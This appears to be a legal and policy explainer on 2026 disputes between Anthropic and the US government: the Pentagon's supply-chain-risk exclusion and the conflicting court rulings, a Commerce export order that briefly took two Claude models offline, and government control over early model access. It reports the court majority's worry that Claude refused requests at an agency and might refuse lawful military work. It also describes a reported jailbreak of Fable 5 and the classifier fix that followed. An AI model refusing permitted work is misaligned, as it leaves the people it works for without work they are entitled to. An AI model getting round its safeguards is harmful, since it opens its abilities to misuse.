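Michael described the problem more broadly in a CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, so defense contractors could not use Claude for their main work. That does not match the court record, in which only two prohibitions remained in dispute. He may have meant the standard terms for companies without a special defense agreement, but he did not say so.

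The Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, as Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued to the appeals court in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The department's best reply is that an exclusion also reaches other contractors' products that contain Claude, while cancelling its own contract would not. Lin accepted that the government had raised this point in her court, but she did not find it in Michael's memo, and she noted that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

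### Two statutes with different tests

Hegseth relied on section 3252 of Title 10, the part of US law on the armed forces, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). According to Lawfare, only one earlier use of either law had become public, in September 2025.

Congress passed what is now section 3252 in 2010 because it feared foreign suppliers could plant malicious code in military computer systems. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it, or otherwise subvert it. FASCSA has a similar list, but it refers to "any person" instead of an adversary and ends with "otherwise manipulate". Much of the litigation in Washington was about whether those differences matter.

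| | Section 3252 | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| What the department must show | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system; exclusion is necessary; nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | Any person may sabotage or manipulate the product to disrupt its use; exclusion is necessary; nothing less intrusive is reasonably available |
| Hostile intent | Required, according to Judge Lin | Not required, according to the D.C. Circuit majority; required, according to the dissent |
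| Warning to the supplier | The statute does not require one | Notice and a chance to reply, which the agency may postpone when national security is urgent |
| Reach | Defense Department purchases for national security systems, including subcontractors | The excluding agency's purchases of information technology, including subcontractors; any agency may use it |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court, under general administrative law | The D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days of the notice |

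The last row shows why Anthropic had to sue twice. On 9 March it filed a complaint in San Francisco against the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders. The same day, it asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the FASCSA determination (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

### The California ruling

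Lin temporarily blocked the orders on 26 March. In her final decision on 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute.

Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

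Lin found much of the evidence of motive in the orders themselves. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company". Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic had kept the same two limits for about two years, and in that time the department had cleared it for secret work and raised no supply chain concern. The orders came one day after Amodei's public refusal.

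The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this partly because the government had also told the court that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract said. She took this as a concession that signing the contract would not have saved the company. This is the least convincing step in her reasoning, because Hegseth's ultimatum had offered to spare the company if it signed. Her argument from the breadth of the orders is stronger, because a worry about military operations cannot explain a permanent ban at agencies with no part in national security, or a ban on private dealings unrelated to the military.

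She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by acting without giving the company notice or a chance to respond. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government had no evidence to the contrary and dropped the claim. If it had given Anthropic a chance to respond, an exchange of letters in February might have cleared this up.

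Lin also held that section 3252 covers hidden acts by an adversary, such as planting malicious code, and does not apply to a supplier that argues openly over contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He declared that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and his letters to Congress did not discuss any. Department regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

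The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Its lawyers suggested that the court should not take his statement literally, since he plainly lacked that power. Lin rejected that argument because companies had already begun to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic in response.

Lin held that Anthropic had not proved its broad claim that the president has no authority to order every agency to stop using a supplier. Her ruling therefore stops agencies from carrying out the order against Anthropic, which she found retaliatory, but does not decide whether a president could issue a similar one for a legitimate reason.

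Lin ruled that Anthropic should get a permanent injunction and that she would set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order. A separate document contains the exact terms. According to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The government may still choose its own suppliers and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She refused a seven-day pause of the injunction.

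The government had appealed her March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, on 2 April. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the ruling in Washington. It is unclear whether the government has appealed the final judgment.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit to review the FASCSA determination (Anthropic, 2026) and asked for an emergency stay two days later. The court refused the stay on 8 April. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order by Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained" risk of financial harm to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran.

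The same three judges heard the case on 19 May. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, lists it as *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, No. 26-1049. The judges later joined it to a second petition, No. 26-1162, which Anthropic filed after the department decided the company's request to reconsider.

Anthropic had far more outside support than the government. Former senior national security officials filed a brief on its side in March and a longer one in April. Former service secretaries, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity also filed briefs supporting it. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, joined another. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the brief supporting the government. The former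 officials' support was useful to Anthropic because the government's case depended on courts deferring to the security judgment of current officials. But former officials cannot claim the same deference, and they do not see current intelligence.

On 25 September the court ruled for the department by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their central finding, that the department had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. Their reasoning can be set out in steps:

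1. FASCSA covers the risk that anyone, hostile or not, may manipulate a product in a way that disrupts the government's use of it.
2. Anthropic trains Claude, builds restrictions into it, and supplies each new version.
3. Claude had refused requests at one agency, and Anthropic had questioned a military operation.
4. The department could reasonably fear that Claude would fail to perform lawful military work that it considered necessary.
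5. A reasonable fear is enough, because courts should resolve doubts in the government's favor where national security is at stake.

The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an AP report carried by myMotherLode. They no longer needed the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that it was enough for them that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

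It is debatable whether the evidence justifies the majority's fear. Lin found that the department tests each new Claude model before using it and decides when to install it, so no update could arrive without its knowledge. But no test covers every situation in a war. A model might refuse an unusual request that nobody had thought to test, and the refusal would be just as harmful if the developer had meant well. The majority's worry is therefore reasonable if it is about unreliable software, but whether Congress meant a law about sabotage to cover unreliable software is a separate question.

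Henderson read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as section 3252. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported her argument that a contractor who openly enforces its own limits does not create the kind of risk the statute covers. The wording partly supports her, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind. The majority can answer that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 although it had used "adversary" in 2010.

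The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), another law firm's account, explains that the judges accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the department had acted against it, but saw no connection between the two. They concluded that the department excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term that the department was entitled to treat as essential. They rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave it a fair chance to object.

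### Why both rulings can stand

The rulings do not formally contradict each other, because they concern different orders under different laws. Lin ruled on Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit ruled only on the FASCSA exclusion. The department can obey both courts by keeping Claude out of its contracts under FASCSA and dropping the other three measures.

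The two readings of the statutes are also compatible. Suppose one supplier hides code in its software that shuts the program down on a foreign government's signal, while another states in its contract that its software won't run certain missions. Lin's reading of section 3252 would let the department exclude only the supplier with the hidden code. The D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA would let it exclude both. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since it did not need to find that Anthropic had a bad motive.

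The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both determinations on 3 March, and the department relied heavily on Michael's memo for both. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for one of them, while the D.C. Circuit found no link between the criticism and the other. The scope of the two cases can explain part of the difference. Lin considered the designation together with a government-wide ban and an unlawful order to contractors, both full of insults, while the appeals court reviewed a narrower measure. But Lin also found evidence of retaliation in the designation papers themselves. It is hard to see how Hegseth could have punished Anthropic for its speech under one statute but not under the other, when he made both determinations on the same day and for the same stated reasons.

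The two courts disagree even more sharply over due process, because Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own cases. On 18 August that court held that the Defense Department should have given Hesai, a Chinese company, notice and a chance to respond before putting it on a public list of Chinese military companies, unless there was a particular need for speed. The next day Anthropic sent the D.C. Circuit a letter about a new decision, very probably the Hesai ruling. The panel still ruled that notice after the exclusion was enough for Anthropic. FASCSA lets an agency postpone notice in urgent cases, which gives the panel a basis for treating Anthropic differently. But Michael's email about being "very close" to a deal, sent the day after the determination, makes the urgency hard to believe.

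Supporters of the department think Lin erred. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer accepts that the government cannot end judicial review just by mentioning national security, but he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military user faces when an important AI supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Lin allowed, but a weaker defense of the orders she struck down, which went far beyond military users.

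### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the D.C. Circuit's decision conflicts with Lin's. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report that draws on Reuters, Anthropic said the judges had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor.

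Other developers have reason to worry too. OpenAI also trains the models it supplies to the department and keeps its own filters on them. If intent is irrelevant, the department could describe OpenAI as able to manipulate a product the military relies on. The department would still have to persuade a court that its fear was reasonable and that no milder measure would be enough. Those tests did not protect Anthropic, even though it had offered to help the department replace it.

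*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank urged the court on 10 November to refuse Anthropic's request for a rehearing, citing the company's own warnings about the threat that frontier models pose to the world. The government filed its opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with the ruling, which interprets a law that every federal agency can use against any technology supplier.

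Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the court will probably grant this one, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then. If it refuses, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

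Despite the dispute, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul. Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The listing seems to support the judges who called the financial risk contained. Lin had already answered a similar argument about the company's growth by noting that the growth came after she had blocked the wider orders. Nobody can say how Anthropic would have fared if its cloud providers had been forced to choose between it and the Pentagon.

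### What contractors must do now

Which rules a company has to follow depends on the customer for each piece of work:

- Defense Department work: The department may bar contractors and subcontractors from using Claude or other Anthropic products to perform its contracts, and it has told some of them to remove these products. Its 180-day removal period ran out at the start of September.
- Work for civilian agencies: The FASCSA exclusion does not apply, and Lin's injunction stops the agencies it covers from enforcing Trump's ban. An agency may still prefer another supplier.
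- Private work: A defense contractor may use Claude for its other customers and may do business with Anthropic, because Lin struck down the order that prohibited this.

An engineering firm that designs parts for the Navy, a civilian science agency and an airline would therefore have to keep Claude out of the Navy project but could use it on the others. But if an engineer uses Claude to write a calculation program for the airline and a colleague later reuses the program for the Navy, the firm may not know whether it has broken its contract. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on work that Claude had helped to produce.

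Steptoe identifies two further uncertainties. By 19 October the department had not posted a formal exclusion order on the System for Award Management, the government's public contractor database. Steptoe considers this posting necessary for the exclusion to apply broadly. Until the department posts an order, a firm that has received no instruction is in a stronger position than one with a letter from its contracting officer. The department has also suggested that contractors may not use Anthropic's products on certain systems even for work outside a defense contract, which may be more than FASCSA allows.

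A sensible defense contractor would first find out where it uses Claude, including inside tools it buys, since a supplier may call the model through an API without saying so. It would then remove Claude from defense work or get the contracting officer's written permission to keep it. It would also prepare to change models quickly, because the full court could reverse the ruling or the department could widen its instructions. Rewriting software for a different model costs money, so contractors that switch may not switch back, and Anthropic could lose some of them permanently even if it wins.

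Michael said on 20 November that the department does not use Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain, and that Anthropic's products are "definitely" still a risk. Meanwhile, other parts of the government have sought access to Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. Michael has called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

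## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

While the Defense Department's exclusion kept Claude from the American military, the Commerce Department used export law in June 2026 to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The models went offline for 18 days, for Americans as well as foreigners. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

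### How export control applies to information

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology need a licence before they leave the country. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, but whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the destination, the customer and the intended use. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Emailing the design of a controlled machine to Toronto is therefore an export, just as shipping the machine would be.

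Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, wherever they were born.

BIS normally controls a new item by publishing a rule that binds every exporter. An is-informed letter is quicker. BIS tells one company in writing that it now needs a licence for a named item or kind of transaction, and the requirement applies at once. The letter is confidential, and a competitor can keep selling a similar product. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

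### Model weights on the control list

BIS first listed model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI diffusion rule, which was mainly about chips, created entry 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. A developer would have needed authorization to send such weights abroad. The rule did not cover open-weight models because, as Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, nobody can practically contain weights once they are public.

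Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) noted at the time that BIS still had to publish a formal notice.

The rule did not end in 2025, though many later accounts say it did. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in 2026 that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). The weights entry was still law. Pillsbury, a law firm, advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, because the government has five years to bring a case.

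When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, the export control list contained an entry for model weights, but his department had promised not to enforce it and he did not rely on it. Commerce revoked the rule behind that entry on 16 November 2026, so weights should no longer have their own entry. BIS can still restrict a particular model's weights by letter.

### From the launch to the shutdown

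Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Anthropic's most powerful models were open to "jailbreaks", or ways around their safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Fable 5 scramble* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The government was concerned that hostile users might bypass the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks.

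The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic knew what it was supposed to fix. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, cited a national security threat without explaining it, and later gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The source also said the government had tested Fable before release and explicitly approved it. An administration official said the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the company had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. In both accounts, officials asked for a withdrawal and did not get one.

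Lutnick's letter came next, and the better evidence dates it to 12 June. Bloomberg obtained a copy bearing that date, according to its report, reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day. Some accounts, including The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, give 13 June, possibly because much of the news coverage appeared that Saturday.

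Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any other country, or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable 5.

The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company shut everyone out because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not whether an engineer in Boston is French or a tourist in Rome is American. Business customers were no easier to sort. Suppose an American software firm has 40 engineers, three of them Canadians on work visas, and its coding tool automatically sends difficult problems to Fable 5. The firm would be passing the Canadians' requests to a controlled model, perhaps without anyone there knowing. Greenberg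 Traurig advised companies to look for hidden connections of this kind.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Reddie suggests that shutting everyone out may also have served a political purpose, since it made the order's harmful effects obvious to every customer. That is possible, but the company faced criminal penalties and had a few hours to act on a Friday evening, which was reason enough to be cautious without a political motive.

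### The case for acting quickly, and Anthropic's answer

The government's best argument starts from Anthropic's own claims. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, so those safeguards were all that kept the general public from the same abilities. When a well-informed company reported a gap in them, officials could not know within a day how wide the gap was. An is-informed letter let them act the same day, and they could reverse a shutdown in a few weeks, unlike a cyberattack.

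One official gave Axios a reason other than the jailbreak: the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. If the government needed time to protect itself against what Mythos-class models can do, a better safeguard on Fable 5 would not have been enough. The same reason would also have applied to any rival model of similar ability, but Lutnick sent a letter only to Anthropic.

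Anthropic replied that the letter did not detail the concern and that it had received only verbal evidence. It had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and found in tests that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule requiring a recall over one narrow jailbreak would stop every frontier developer from releasing models. The company supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress creates it and the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

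Anthropic ran the tests itself, so they deserve some suspicion, but outsiders mostly agreed with the results. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. By that Sunday evening, more than 40 security specialists, including the chief executive of Sophos and a researcher at Nvidia, had signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions. They argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers.

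The government has published no evaluation to compare with this. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such evaluations. Yet Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested both the original and the later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's specialists do not seem to have thought the original safeguards were weak enough to justify a recall. They may have reached that view only after the letter went out, in which case the order came before the evaluation.

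An export control was also a strange way to prevent misuse, since American criminals can misuse a model as easily as foreign ones. The order didn't bar Americans from using the models, and they lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate American users from foreign ones. Officials had first asked for a complete withdrawal, and the letter had that effect. In effect, they used export law to recall a product, though no statute clearly lets Commerce recall an AI model.

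Administration officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Trump's executive order of 2 June, but compliance with that order was voluntary.

### What had changed by 30 June

Anthropic technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June without reaching an agreement, and daily talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick eased the order for the first time. His second letter lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), and Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time.

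On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

Anthropic made a small technical change. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 now passes a blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

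Anthropic's promises to the government were broader. When a new model substantially advances what AI can do in areas that matter to national security, the company will let officials test the model and its safeguards before a wide release. It will report serious jailbreaks quickly, share its threat reports before publishing them, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. Even so, without any new law, Commerce went from complaining about one fault to having a say in how Anthropic prepares future models.

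Anthropic also proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available.
2. Breadth: how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. Ease of weaponization: how much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
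4. Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion, because other models could do the same. Officials who disagreed would have had to dispute a particular score. The scale is only a voluntary proposal, and someone would still have to decide what score justifies taking a model offline.

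The government kept its power to restrict access to models after Fable 5 returned. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit who gets a model. Bove considered the risk of another shutdown a problem for Anthropic's plans to go public, though the listing went ahead in November.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

The answer depends on what the foreign user receives. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might be controlling: the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any access to the running model.

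| What the foreigner receives | Example | Is it an export under the rules as BIS has read them? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | An engineer in London downloads the model's files | Almost certainly |
| Controlled technical information in an answer | A user abroad obtains a design for a restricted radar part | Arguably, for that answer |
| Ordinary use | A Canadian lawyer asks for a summary of a contract | Probably not |

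BIS has considered the third case before, though not for AI. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised that remote use of software on a provider's server is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Businesses have relied on these opinions since, and BIS still has them on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Using Fable 5 looks much the same, since the weights stay on the server.

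Congress seems to have read the law this way too. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items, and the bill was still pending in June. Courts give limited weight to bills that haven't become law, but it is hard to see why the House would pass this one if BIS already had the power.

Applying the order to foreigners inside the United States raises a further difficulty, because the deemed-export rule covers them only when a company "releases" technology or source code to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 BIS rule explaining that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A person who types a question into Fable 5 likewise does not learn how Anthropic built it.

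Commerce could reply that a model's answers can reveal a great deal if someone collects enough of them. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing the answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An expert can laboriously work back from object code to something like the source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code.

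That comparison is sound, but it only helps foreigners in the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. Commerce could argue that distillation by a laboratory in Shanghai transfers the model's abilities abroad a little at a time. That argument would justify limits on suspicious bulk use, but not cutting off a Canadian lawyer.

The other reply is that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology if they explain how to make or use a controlled item, just as they would be if an engineer wrote them. An article in Just Security argues that a foreign adversary could benefit from such answers without obtaining the weights. This is the government's strongest theory, but Lutnick didn't use it. He put the licence requirement on the models as a whole and, according to Mayer Brown, did not identify which controlled items they would help anyone to develop or use.

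The two legal grounds that he did cite also have problems. One is a regulation that allows is-informed letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. A cyber model could plausibly interest those services, but Lutnick applied the requirement to every foreign person, including citizens of close allies, whose governments were unhappy to lose the models. The other is the 2018 Act's section on interim controls for emerging technologies, which requires consultation and public notice. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had complied (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

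The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might also have used an exception for software already in wide circulation. This argument seems weak because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, but none had a copy. The company would also have trouble arguing that access transfers nothing while claiming that it had distributed the software.

Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, that the order had a plausible legal framework. Judging by the published text, the order looks defensible as applied to Anthropic employees who handle the weights and come from the countries the regulation names. To defend it for ordinary customers, who were nearly everyone affected, Commerce would probably have had to persuade a court that BIS had been wrong about remote access since 2009.

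### What notice and appeal a company has

BIS doesn't have to warn a company before sending it an is-informed letter. Kessler told the House committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, don't have to approve such a letter, and that this one had no interagency review. BIS also doesn't have to invite public comment, as it often does for a general rule.

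Once the letter arrives, the company can apply for a licence, which works for a chip maker with ten foreign customers but makes little sense for a service with hundreds of millions of users. BIS's general regulations also allow a company to appeal an administrative decision to the under secretary within 45 days, though the decision normally stays in force during the appeal. In this case the appeal would have gone to Kessler, whose boss had signed the letter.

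Fighting the order in court is harder than fighting most agency decisions. The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge an agency's reasoning. A challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. When the Defense Department excluded Anthropic under FASCSA, the company at least had a right to notice and a chance to reply, even if these came late, and the law specified a court where it could challenge the decision.

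Anthropic negotiated over the order, while one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving little for the court to cancel, and the court appears not to have ruled on the legal question.

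Congress gets no formal notice of these letters either. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send Congress their new rules, but it exempts rules that apply only to a named company. That exemption probably covers the letter that took two models offline worldwide. It did not cover Commerce's 2025 announcement about the weights rule, which the GAO held was a general policy that should have gone to Congress.

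## Who decides which customers get a new model first

While Anthropic was negotiating in June 2026 to get its models back online, the White House was deciding how much say it should have over models that nobody outside a lab had used. Developers often give a new model to chosen customers before everyone else, mainly to find faults. The choice matters more when a model can find and exploit flaws in other people's software, because whoever has it first can repair or exploit those flaws before anyone else knows they exist. Anthropic chose these customers itself in April, but by July, according to press reports, government officials were choosing them, a power Congress had given nobody.

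### Anthropic's list for Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, in early April. In testing, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and instead let about 50 organizations use it to test their own systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

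Federal agencies also wanted access to Mythos, even though the Defense Department was in court defending its exclusion of Anthropic. The Energy and Treasury departments help protect the electricity grid and the banks, and they could use Mythos to find where an attacker might get in. An official said in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* that "every agency except War wants to" use Anthropic's products. Yet the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, was already using Mythos.

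In late April, Anthropic planned to give about 70 more organizations access to the model, and the White House objected. Officials feared misuse, and a few unauthorized users in a private online forum had already gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Officials also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organizations without slowing the government's own use.

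The breach gave the government good reason, as a regulator, to fear misuse, because every new customer brings more staff with passwords to steal. But in worrying about computing power, the government was acting as a customer, asking a supplier to turn other buyers away so that its own service would not suffer. It may deserve priority if the NSA is using the model to protect everybody's systems. But officials could have claimed that priority openly under the Defense Production Act, which, unlike an informal objection, shields the supplier from lawsuits.

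The White House had no specific authority to block the expansion and no threshold for when to do so, according to *Government control of AI has begun* in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. Anthropic could have ignored the request, but that might have worsened an already bad relationship. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The article nevertheless argued that companies should not decide alone how such abilities spread. By early June Anthropic had enlarged Glasswing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, though it is unclear whether the White House had dropped its objection.

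### The June order

The White House then tried to turn requests like this into a procedure. In the spring, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, one early draft of which would have made vetting mandatory. In May Trump rejected a version that asked for 90 days of access before release. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which asks for up to 30 days, and compliance is voluntary.

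The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells the NSA and other agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask the government whether a model in development would be covered. If it would, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

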